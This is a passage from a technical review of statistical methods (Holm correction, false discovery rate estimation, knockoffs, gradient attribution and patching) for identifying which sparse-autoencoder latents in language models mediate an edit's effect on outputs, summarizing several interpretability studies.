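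This test is valid because any feature that is not a mediator lacks at least one link. The p-value for a missing link is at or below $t$ with probability at most $t$, and $p_{\max}$ can be that low only if this p-value is too. If both links are missing and the p-values are independent, $p_{\max}$ is at or below $t$ with probability only $t^2$. At a threshold of 0.01, that is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, so the test is then much stricter than the threshold implies.

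Suppose an SAE has 131,000 latents, none of which affects $Y$, and 10% of them respond to $W$ strongly enough that the test always detects it. With a threshold of 0.01 on each p-value, the expected numbers of false findings are

$$117{,}900 \times 0.01^2 \approx 12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 13{,}100 \times 0.01 = 131 .$$

About 12 errors come from latents with neither link and 131 from latents that respond to $W$. The responding latents make up 10% of the total but produce more than 90% of the errors.

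The figure of 12 depends on the two p-values being independent. If part of the edit's effect bypasses the listed features and the second test does not hold $W$ fixed, a latent that correlates with $W$ by chance will also tend to correlate with $Y$. The same latents would then tend to have two small p-values, and in the worst case about 1,179 latents with neither link would pass.

### The Holm correction

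Holm's method limits the probability of even one false finding to at most $\alpha$. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Every feature before that point counts as a finding.

Gultchin and colleagues used this correction with $\alpha = 0.01$, but only for the first criterion, after the lasso had chosen features for the second. It therefore gave no protection against features that respond to the intervention but were kept by the lasso by mistake, because their link to $W$ is real and a stricter test will still confirm it.

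Applying Holm's method to $p_{\max}$ would cover both links. With 131,000 latents, the first threshold would be 0.01/131,000, or about 0.00000008, and the expected number of false findings would be close to zero. But a real mediator would have to pass this threshold on both tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given link, an analyst would need about 3.3 times as many cases as with a threshold of 0.01.

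### Estimating the mixture of null cases

Exploratory work can usually tolerate a few errors, so analysts often control the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of false findings among the selected features. With the usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, analysts assume that up to $m \times t$ false findings will pass a threshold $t$, then pick the largest $t$ at which this number is an acceptable share of the features that pass.

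For $p_{\max}$ this estimate is far too high. In the example it gives 1,310 false findings at a threshold of 0.01, when the true expectation is 143. A better estimate takes account of how many latents lack both links. Shi, Chen and Wang's version has four steps:

1. Count the latents with $p_W$ above some value, such as 0.5. Latents that do not respond to $W$ have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them are above 0.5, while almost none of the responding latents are. In the example the count is about 58,950. Doubling it gives 117,900, so the estimated share of latents that do not respond, $\hat\pi_0$, is 90%.
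2. Estimate the number of false findings at threshold $t$ as $m\,[\hat\pi_0 t^2 + (1-\hat\pi_0)\,t]$, which is 143 when $t$ is 0.01.
3. Divide by the number of latents that pass.
4. Use the largest $t$ for which this ratio is no higher than the target.

In the example, about 143 latents pass at 0.01, so the ratio is about 1 and the analyst learns that nearly all the findings are false. If the example also included 1,000 real mediators with links so strong that they always pass, the Benjamini–Hochberg method would need a threshold of about 0.0008 to keep the false discovery rate at 10%. The mixture estimate would allow a threshold of about 0.0074, which would help find any weaker mediators.

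Step 2 treats every latent that does not respond to $W$ as having neither link. This is reasonable only if a negligible share of latents affect the outcome without responding to the intervention, as Shi, Chen and Wang assume. A network could easily violate this assumption, since "say a capital" is such a feature. If 5,000 of the 131,000 latents were of this kind, about 50 of them would pass by chance at a threshold of 0.01, but the formula would allow for only 0.5.

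Other methods estimate the share of each null case. *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses* (Xu and Chan, 2026) describes three of them. DACT uses the shares as weights to build a new p-value, HDMT uses them to adjust the threshold, and M-DACT does both.

Xu and Chan's own method first discards features that seem to have neither link. It relies on the fact that, when both links are absent, the larger p-value is spread evenly between the smaller one and 1. Stretching that range to run from 0 to 1 gives a new p-value,

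$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}{1 - p_{\min}},$$

which in large samples is independent of the smaller one. The analyst can therefore use $p_{\min}$ to screen the features and $p_{\text{new}}$ to test the survivors, without setting aside separate data for each stage. By default the screen keeps at most half of the candidates, so the correction for multiple tests is milder. But it does little about the 13,100 latents that respond to $W$, because most of them pass the screen.

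### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that serves as its control. The method avoids p-values and can work with complicated models of the outcome. Dai and Zheng set out the steps for a single outcome:

1. Generate a copy of every feature without using $Y$. The copies must resemble the originals so closely that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.
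2. Fit a model that predicts $Y$ from the originals and copies together, and record the importance of each original, $Z_i$, and of its copy, $\tilde Z_i$.
3. Calculate the difference $D_i = Z_i - \tilde Z_i$.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies the condition below, where $q$ is the target false discovery rate, and keep the features with $D_i \ge t$:

$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : D_i \le -t\}}{\#\{i : D_i \ge t\}} \le q .$$

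If a feature adds no information about $Y$ once the others are known, the model is equally likely to rely more on the feature or on its copy, so $D_i$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with $D_i$ far below zero is therefore an estimate of how many uninformative features have $D_i$ equally far above zero.

Dai and Zheng warn that running this procedure once for $W$ and once for $Y$, then keeping the features on both lists, does not control the false discovery rate. Suppose each list has 100 features, 10 of them false, and the only 5 real mediators are on both lists. If the 10 false entries on each list are correct entries on the other, the lists share 25 features, and 20 of them (80%) are not mediators.

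The solution is to multiply the two differences and apply step 4 to the product. A real mediator tends to have two positive differences, which give a positive product. If either link is absent, its difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, and so is the product. This holds for all three null cases, so the analyst does not have to estimate how common each one is. But the two differences must be independent, which Dai and Zheng ensured by taking them from separate data sets.

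*Model-free High Dimensional Mediator Selection with False Discovery Rate Control* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a single data set containing the intervention, the mediators and the outcome, and calls this version GKMS. For nonlinear models, the proof requires using different cases for the two links. The simulations did not split the cases this way, but the false discovery rate still stayed below the 20% target. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and 100 candidates that affected the outcome only in pairs, GKMS found 75% to 87% of the mediators, with a false discovery rate of 8% to 12%. None of the five other methods found more than 17%. Those methods look mainly for separate effects, and this simulation had almost none.

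Wang and colleagues also applied GKMS to 1,097 patients with mild cognitive impairment, to find which of 555 brain measurements mediate the relationship between gender and cognitive decline. GKMS selected the volumes of the hippocampus and amygdala, among others. Gender and brain volume were not randomized, so these are only associations consistent with mediation.

### What each method holds fixed

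The mediator-selection methods hold different things fixed when testing a feature's link to the outcome, so they do not all test the same claim. The table adds CHIMA (Osarfo, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a method designed for strongly correlated mediators. FADMT is Shi, Chen and Wang's method.

| Method | Held fixed when testing the link to the outcome | Model of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 criteria | The other features and the covariates | Linear in the features |
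| Two-stage test | The intervention and the covariates | Linear, one feature at a time |
| FADMT | The intervention and the other features | Linear |
| CHIMA | The intervention and the other features | Linear |
| GKMS | The intervention, the other features and the covariates | Linear or nonlinear |

The two-stage test does not hold the other features fixed, so a seaport latent could pass just because it often co-occurs with the California latents. Xu and Chan chose this approach because the p-values are easy to obtain and because many users only want to know whether a variable is a mediator by itself.

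Unlike the second criterion, all four newer methods hold the intervention fixed. This protects against effects that bypass the listed features, but it can leave too little variation to study. Because the exact edit and the full prompt together determine every latent, these methods are useful only when $W$ and $Z$ are summaries, such as the type of edit and the topic of the prompt.

Holding many correlated features fixed also makes the p-values less reliable. To address this, FADMT estimates a few factors that many features share and removes them from each feature before testing its link to the outcome. Shi, Chen and Wang simulated 300 cases with 500 candidate features. Of these features, 250 responded to the intervention, and 10 of those 250 also affected the outcome. FADMT kept the false discovery rate within its 10% target under all five patterns of correlation they tried. Without the adjustment,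 the same procedure often exceeded the target when correlations were strong. Every candidate that affected the outcome also responded to the intervention, so the simulation did not test the assumption that outcome-only features are rare.

CHIMA accounts for correlation between candidates when it shortens the list, before testing. Many methods shorten the list by ranking each candidate's association separately, which can fill it with features that merely correlate with a mediator. CHIMA instead ranks candidates using a regression on all of them together. With 400 cases and 6,000 or 8,000 candidates, it keeps the top 67 and tests those. In simulations with 4 or 6 real mediators and correlations as high as 0.85, it outperformed three earlier methods.

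### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE trained on the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The outcome was the label, positive or negative, that a person had given to a sentence from a film review. Enkhbayar tested the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 latents that had the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. The procedure kept 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and the formula in step 4 implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

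If the guarantee holds, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false on average. The guarantee requires the copies to mimic the latents well. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the latents followed a normal distribution, but an SAE latent is never negative and is often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of the sentences.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because a latent can also miss the threshold when its link to sentiment is too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences or when another latent carries the same information.

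Even a perfect knockoff procedure controls only false associations. A finding counts as false if the latent adds no information about the outcome beyond the other latents in the analysis. A latent that predicts the outcome through a hidden common cause does add information, so selecting it doesn't count as an error. All of the roughly 116 correct findings could in principle be associations of this kind.

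Enkhbayar's study has a further limitation because it used the human label as the outcome, not the model's output. The model might represent a review's sentiment in a latent and never use it. The study also had no intervention, so it did not test the first criterion. Enkhbayar notes that an association need not imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions on the latents.

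### No conditional independence test is always valid

All of these methods rely on assumptions about how the variables depend on one another, and a better test would not remove the need for them. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves this for tests of whether two variables are independent given a third that is continuous. If such a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time for every possible distribution, it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, so it does no better than reporting a dependence in a random 5% of studies.

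The difficulty arises when the third variable is continuous. No two cases then share exactly the same value, so the analyst must assume that cases with similar values behave similarly. Without this assumption, a sufficiently irregular dependence on the third variable could look like a direct link between the other two.

Shah and Peters note two exceptions. If the third variable takes only a few values, such as two types of prompt, the analyst can test for independence within each type. A valid test also exists if the analyst knows how one of the two variables is distributed given the third.

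The second exception makes the first criterion easy to test in an experiment. If a researcher tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to edit it, the distribution of $W$ given $Z$ is known exactly. The researcher can then simulate new coin tosses thousands of times, keeping the recorded features fixed, and count how often the simulated association is at least as strong as the real one. The resulting p-value is valid however complicated the prompts are.

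The second criterion has no such shortcut, because it holds fixed thousands of continuous latents whose values nobody assigned at random. Knockoffs use the same exception by assuming that the joint distribution of the features is known. A researcher can at least estimate that distribution from a very large number of prompts, since this does not require measuring $Y$.

Shah and Peters also propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. To apply it to the second criterion, an analyst would predict both the latent and the outcome from the other latents, multiply the two prediction errors for each case, and test whether the average product is zero. The test is valid if both predictions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$ as the number of cases $n$ grows. With 10,000 cases and variables of variance 1, mean squared errors of 0.01 would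 be too large, because their product is exactly $1/n$. The test also misses any dependence that leaves the average product at zero.

### Too much data

With enough data, the opposite problem arises, and correct tests flag too many latents to be useful. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) is a study of how to find which SAE latents respond to a randomised treatment. SAE latents rarely represent only one thing, so a latent that mainly represents one thing may also respond slightly to another. Mencattini and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, the probability of flagging every such latent approaches 1.

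Even after correction for multiple tests, any nonzero shift in a latent becomes statistically significant with a large enough sample. If the treatment shifts a latent by $\tau$ and the latent's standard deviation is $\sigma$, the test statistic grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}\,\tau/\sigma$, where $n$ is the sample size. The cutoff for $m$ tests grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log m}$ and does not depend on $n$.

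In their illustration, one latent equals the affected quantity and all the others pick up 1% of it. If the treatment shifts the main latent by one standard deviation, it shifts each of the others by about 0.01 standard deviations. With 131,000 latents and the first Holm threshold from the earlier example, a test has an even chance of detecting each of these smaller shifts at about 1.2 million cases. Few biologists have that many cases, but a researcher can run a language model on a million prompts.

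These features respond to the intervention, so they meet the first criterion and are not false findings. The second criterion would exclude those with no link to the outcome, but with enough data even a negligible weight becomes statistically significant. It therefore helps to rank features by the size of their contribution as well as by significance. A feature's contribution is the shift that the intervention causes in it, multiplied by its weight.

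Mencattini and colleagues instead look for one representative latent for each affected concept. Their procedure, Neural Effect Search, tests all the latents, keeps the one with the largest significant effect, then retests the others while holding that latent fixed. It repeats this until no remaining latent is significant. On images of faces with two simulated effects, it usually found both, while the precision of the standard tests fell as the sample grew.

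The first criterion does not hold the other features fixed, because doing so can create false dependences or hide a mediator. Neural Effect Search runs both risks. Its proof assumes that the false dependences are small and that each affected concept has its own main latent.

Mencattini and colleagues also tried the procedure on 44 videos of ants from a randomised experiment. They did not correct for multiple tests because there were so few videos. The procedure returned two of the 4,608 latents. One was the best predictor of grooming, a behaviour that earlier studies had found to respond to the treatment. The other responded to a black mark in the background, and was returned because every video with that mark happened to be in the same treatment group. Randomising more videos would probably have removed the association with the mark, but it would also have made small leaks in other latents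 easier to detect.

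## Why features that predict an output often do not change it

Controlling the false discovery rate removes most chance associations, but a latent can have a real and stable association with an output and still have almost no influence on it. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Switching off the latent ranked first by association raised the probability to only 0.353, while switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The first intervention had the smaller effect even though it changed the activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it is not evidence of how common such cases are.

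### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of claim, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. The table applies them to a latent that might be involved in refusals.

| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The latent is more active on prompts that the model refuses | Recorded activations and outputs |
| Intervention | Switching the latent off makes the model refuse less often | Runs with the latent on and off, averaged over prompts |
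| Counterfactual | The model refused this prompt, but would have answered it with the latent off | Two runs of the same prompt that differ only in the latent |

An average effect can hide changes on individual prompts. Suppose switching off the latent turns ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals. The refusal rate stays the same, even though the outcome changed on 20 prompts. Comparing each prompt's output with the latent on and off would reveal these changes. If the model samples its output, both runs need to use the same random draws.

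If a researcher assigns edits at random, the first criterion supports a causal claim about the edits. The second criterion still supports only an association, because the researcher did not set the latents.

### What recorded activations leave open

Recorded activations contain no information about how the output depends on directions in which they never vary. Suppose an analyst records two activation values, $p$ and $q$, and the output $Y$. The activations are (0, 0) on one prompt and (1, 0) on another, and the outputs are 0 and 1. Networks that compute $Y = p$, $Y = p + 5q$ and $Y = p - 5q$ all fit these records, but raising $q$ by 1 would change their outputs by 0, 5 and −5, respectively. No analysis of the records can distinguish these networks, because $q$ was 0 both times.

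Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let $Y(h)$ be the output that the network computes from activations $h$, and let $V$ be the set of all directions spanned by differences between the recorded activation vectors. Pick one recorded vector $h_0$ and any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$, and define a second output function:

$$Y_\zeta(h) = Y(h) + \zeta^\top (h - h_0).$$

1. For every recorded $h$, the difference $h - h_0$ lies in $V$, so the extra term is zero. The two functions give the same outputs, and every correlation, test and regression gives the same result for both.
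2. Adding an edit $u$ to a recorded $h$ makes the extra term $\zeta^\top u$. The effect of the edit therefore differs between the two functions by that amount.
3. If some part of $u$, written $u_\perp$, lies outside $V$, set $\zeta = t\,u_\perp$. The difference is then $t\,\lVert u_\perp \rVert^2$, which can be any number, positive or negative, depending on $t$.

The records are therefore consistent with any effect. If the edit varies from prompt to prompt, as an ablation does, the same argument applies to its average.

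The proof assumes that the analyst cannot rule out the second function. The conclusion would not apply to someone who knew, for example, that the output does not depend on any direction outside $V$. It also does not apply to anyone with access to the network, who can make the edit and measure the result.

The result matters most when prompts are few or similar. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose activations can differ in at most ten directions, while the models have between 768 and 4,096 activations per token. For a typical latent, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering edit lay outside the recorded directions. A large and varied collection of prompts would cover many more directions. If it covered all of them, this obstacle would disappear, but the probe could still be wrong for other reasons.

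### Three sources of error in a probe

A probe here is a linear regression of the output on a latent's score, which measures how far the activations at the last token point in the latent's direction. If an edit changes the score, the probe implies that the output will change by $\rho$, the regression slope times the change in score.

Guo and colleagues compare $\rho$ with an estimate based on the network's gradient, $\nabla Y(h)$, which lists how fast the output changes as each activation rises. Multiplying the gradient by the edit $\Delta(h)$ and averaging over prompts gives the edit's first-order effect, which they call its attribution:

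$$a = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla Y(h)\big].$$

The gap between the two has exactly three parts. Write $\bar u$ for the average edit and $\bar g$ for the average gradient. Write $v$ for the typical difference in the whole activation vector between prompts whose scores differ by as much as the edit changes the score. Then

$$\rho - a = \underbrace{(\rho - v^\top \bar g)}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top \bar g}_{\text{omitted variables}} + \underbrace{(\bar u^\top \bar g - a)}_{\text{uneven edits}} .$$

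The identity holds because the intermediate terms cancel. It is useful because each part has a separate cause, and a researcher can estimate all three from one gradient per prompt.

- **Curvature.** The probe's slope comes from comparing different prompts, while the gradient is the slope at each prompt. The two can differ when the output is a curved function of the activations. Guo and colleagues call this part the Stein residual.
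- **Omitted variables.** When a latent's score is higher in the data, other activations usually differ too, and the probe credits the latent with their effects. An edit to the latent leaves those other activations alone.
- **Uneven edits.** An ablation changes the activations more on prompts where the latent is more active. If the output is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong answer. This part is zero for steering that adds the same vector to every prompt.

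Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

| Source of error | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe implies | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | $h^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variables | Two identical coordinates, $(X, X)$ | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Uneven edits | 0 or 2, equally often | $h^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −1/2 | −1 |

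In the second row, the output always equals the first coordinate in the data, so a probe on that coordinate has a slope of 1 and fits perfectly. But the network computes the output from the second coordinate alone, so adding 1 to the first has no effect. In the formula, $v = (1, 1)$ because the coordinates always move together, $\bar u = (1, 0)$ because the edit changes only the first, and $\bar g = (0, 1)$. The omitted-variable part is $(0, 1)^\top (0, 1) = 1$, which is the whole gap between the probe's slope and the edit's effect. More data would not help because the two coordinates would still be identical.

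The third row also shows that the probe can be more accurate than the first-order effect. Setting the activation to 0 changes the output by 0 on half the prompts and by −1 on the other half, so the real average effect is −1/2, as the probe implies. The gradient gives −1 because it extends the slope at 2 all the way to 0, but the curve flattens out along the way, so gradient estimates need to be checked against real interventions.

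### How large the gap is

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving an antonym and adding two numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts, then used 1,755 other prompts to measure the latents' effects on the log probability of the correct answer.

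Each comparison used only prompts with the same task, answer and length. A probe fitted to all the prompts in a task would have mostly reflected differences between these groups, which accounted for a median of 63% to 82% of its slope.

They selected latents using FDFI, a measure of predictive importance that allows for correlations between latents. This gave 756 combinations of latent and task that they could evaluate. For steering along each latent's direction, the first-order effect had a median size of 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model. The contributions from curvature and omitted variables each had a median size between 40% and 92% of the slope.

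Some of this gap is noise, because a slope estimated from a few prompts is often too large in absolute value. Guo and colleagues simulated what noise alone would produce if the true slope equalled the first-order effect. The simulated median ratio was between 6.7% and 22.6%, depending on the model, and exceeded the observed ratio in all 20,000 simulations for each model, so noise does not explain the whole gap. It could, however, explain much of the disagreement in sign. Among the 141 combinations in which both quantities were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

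They then compared both predictions with real interventions. In all 380 cases, which were chosen for their large probe slopes, the gradient predicted the measured steering effect more accurately than the probe did. But the steering steps were so small that the median change in the answer's probability was below 0.1%, and a gradient is by definition accurate for small enough steps.

Ablation is a harder test because it removes a latent's whole contribution. In more than 43,000 ablations, each of a single latent on a single prompt, the gradient gave the correct sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was one, depending on the model. The probe was correct in 17% to 35% of them.

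The probe did worse than chance because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It used only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever the latent was active only on earlier tokens. Averaging the latent's score over all the tokens nearly eliminated this problem, but the probe's predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in 16% to 54% of cases.

### Where the gradient stops being accurate

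A gradient is the slope at the current activations, so it becomes unreliable when an edit is large enough to change that slope. In the cubic example, the first-order estimate of the effect of adding 1 is 3, but the actual average effect is 4.

Guo and colleagues tested this by steering with larger steps. When the step equaled a latent's highest recorded activation, the gradient was wrong by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected latents. At five times that step, the share rose to between 65% and 74%.

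The gradient's usefulness for choosing latents declined in the same way. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the largest predicted effect was also the one with the largest measured effect per unit of steering:

| Ranking by | Step of one standard deviation | Step of one maximum activation | Step of five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order effect | 28 | 16 | 5 |
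| FDFI score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Choosing at random would succeed about 3.3 times. Association therefore barely helped to find the most influential latent on the shortlist, and the gradient helped only slightly more at the largest step. The gradient is more reliable for studying ordinary edits than for studying strong steering, because ordinary edits seldom push a latent far beyond its usual range.

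### Latents that respond to inputs and latents that shape outputs

Many features may predict an output without changing it because they mainly represent the text the model has already read. Arad and colleagues measured how strongly a feature responds to particular words and how strongly it promotes them in the output.

Both measurements start with the logit lens, which treats a latent's direction as if it were the network's final activations and converts it into a score for each possible next token. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the list $L$. These are the tokens the latent would promote most if it acted directly on the output.

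The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, $T$, that are also in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}.$$

The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the latent strongly. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and calculated

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{N}\Big)\, p ,$$

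where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ its rank among all possible next tokens and $N$ the size of the vocabulary. A high score means that amplifying the latent makes the model likely to produce a word from its list.

The latent for "primary", which did not change the topic of the text when amplified, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A latent for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent description of a girl with messy hair.

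Few of the 6,800 latents sampled from two Gemma 2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Latents in between usually scored low on both, but they could still matter. For example, a middle-layer latent for a state could affect the answer by activating later latents, without directly promoting any word on its own list.

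Mediators could still be common despite the small overlap, because the input score measures a match between words, which is much narrower than the first criterion. In the Dallas example, a latent that promotes "Sacramento" might become active on the word "is" at the end of the prompt. Its input score would be zero, because "is" would not be on its list, but it would still respond to the edit and change the answer.

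Output scores helped to choose latents for steering. Arad and colleagues amplified each latent while the model generated short texts, then counted how many words from the latent's list appeared in each text. The average was about 0.5–0.6 for all latents and 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing latents at random did not significantly change the average. Using only latents from later layers gave an average of about 0.8, so the score adds information beyond the layer.

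This comparison favours the output score somewhat, because the same list of words defines both the score and success. AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent test, in which another language model rates the text for fluency, relevance to the concept and adherence to instructions. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but they measure it against lower baselines published by the benchmark's creators, which their own unfiltered runs did not reproduce. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

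### Steering one concept often moves others

A latent can also change the output in ways that its label does not suggest. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The latents looked well separated by standard measures of association. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several latents.

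The researchers then steered the latent most strongly correlated with each value of a concept, such as past tense or positive sentiment. They used a classifier on the model's final layer to measure how each value's log-odds changed, and defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{size of the effect on the intended value}}{\text{total size of the effects on values of other concepts}} .$$

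Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and SAE. At 0.25, the side effects total four times the intended effect. Since each total covers seven to nine other values, a typical side effect would be about half as large as the intended one. Some individual latents were much more selective, with scores of up to 1.29.

Interactions between latents were not the cause, because steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every case. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* found much larger departures from additivity on exam questions, perhaps because answering those takes more computation than shifting a classifier's output on a short sentence. In both cases, knowing whether effects add up does not tell an analyst which concepts a single latent affects.

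Mueller and colleagues steered each latent at five times its highest activation, so some of the side effects may come from the strength of the intervention. Their selection method may also have contributed, because choosing the most correlated latents favours those that detect a concept in the input. Either way, if steering a "sentiment" latent changes the outcome, the latent has an effect, but sentiment may not be the reason.

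The kind of effect can even change as the steering gets stronger. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose most activating texts contained disclaimers like those a model might make about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At moderate amplification, it often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At the strongest setting, the disclaimers disappeared.

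Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found three latents that they could suppress one at a time without harming unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe. When they suppressed all three together, the recipes became sentence frames filled with placeholder words. To check whether a larger distortion of the activations was enough to cause this, they pushed the activations by a matching amount in random directions. A strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 answers with the three latents suppressed, but only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The damage therefore depended on which directions they changed as well as on the size of the change.

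### The same latent in different contexts

The same intervention on the same latent can have different effects on different prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma 2 2B with three types of SAE. They switched off a latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active, recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and compared the directions of these changes. If the latent always raised and lowered the same tokens in the same proportions, all the changes would point the same way.

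Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of latents. One group helped the model recall which country a city is in. The other was active in nearly all examples of tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text or applying an invented rule. They call the first group value-like and the second pointer-like, after the distinction in programming between a value and a reference to where a value is stored.

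| | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| Latents analysed | 10,632 | 239 |
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Some other low-dimensional pattern | 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE | 3 latents |

Most of the remaining latents had diffuse effects or fit none of the patterns the researchers tested for. Consistent directions were therefore rare in both groups, although value-like latents more often had effects confined to a few directions.

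The pointer-like latents can matter even though their effects are inconsistent. When Hoang and colleagues switched off the nine from one SAE on a task that required matching words to labels, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. A latent that helps with copying should have varied effects, because it must promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

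Whether an effect counts as consistent therefore depends on how the outcome $Y$ is defined. The copying latent promotes different words on different prompts, but it might raise the probability of the correct word on all of them. Its effect could then be stable when $Y$ is the log probability of the correct word but erratic when $Y$ is the log probability of "apple".

### Predictive scores as a first screen

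Association is still useful for shortening a list of candidates because it takes little compute to measure. An SAE with 32 active latents per token can have up to 320 different active latents on a ten-token prompt. Recording them all takes one run of the model, while ablating each one separately takes up to 320 more.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can choose latents using activation data alone. Ten agents searched dictionaries of 131,072 latents for the best one for each of 20 concepts. They could write texts and see which latents responded, but they could not steer. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for how well its latents distinguished texts about the concept from other texts, compared with 98.92 for latents chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' latents scored 57.75. The experts had an advantage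 in steering because some of their latents came from public collections of steering examples. Even so, activation data was enough to find latents that responded to the right texts, but it was much less helpful for finding ones that changed what the model wrote.

The choice of predictive score also matters. Guo and colleagues used several methods to pick sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by first-order effect changed the answer more than sets chosen by simple correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also changed it more than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average difference was compatible with zero. A score that allows for correlations between latents, as FDFI does, may therefore produce a useful shortlist, even though its ranking within that shortlist is close to worthless.

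When a researcher has the network's weights and the outcome is a simple function of its output, there is less reason to use predictive scores. One gradient calculation per prompt gives a first-order estimate of every active latent's effect on the outcome, and it takes about as much compute as recording the activations. Predictive scores are more valuable when no useful gradient exists, for example when people rate a long answer that the model generated one token at a time.

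Any screen can also discard latents that matter. A latent that is equally active on every prompt has no association with the output, yet switching it off might ruin every answer. This problem is less likely with mediators, because they respond to the intervention and so vary when the data include both edited and unedited prompts. The greater risk is that two mediators with opposite effects rise and fall together, so each looks unrelated to the output. A loose threshold won't reliably keep such a pair on the list for testing, but adding every latent that responds strongly to the edit will.

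## Measuring a feature's total, direct and indirect effects inside a network

Associations can shorten a list of candidate features, but to find out what a feature does, a researcher has to change it and rerun the network. This turns the two statistical criteria into measurements. For one prompt and one edit, there are three steps:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and on the edited one, and record the feature's value each time. The difference is the edit's total effect on the feature, which corresponds to the first criterion.
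2. Run the original prompt again, change the feature by that amount, and hold the other candidates at their original values. The change in the output is the feature's direct effect, which corresponds to the second criterion.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the feature at its value from the edited run, but let everything downstream of it respond. The change in the output is the edit's indirect effect through the feature.

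Copying a value from one run into another, as in step 3, is patching.

### Four runs of a small network

For example, a network might have two layers, each of which adds its output to its input, as the layers of a language model do. The first layer's output is twice its input, and the second's is its input squared. If the network receives 1, the first layer passes on 1 + 2 = 3, and the network's final output is 3 + 9 = 12. The edit changes the network's input from 0 to 1. The feature $\phi$ is the number the first layer adds, so it rises from 0 to 2.

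| Input | Feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (edited) | 2 | 12 |
| 0 | 2, patched from the edited run | 6 |
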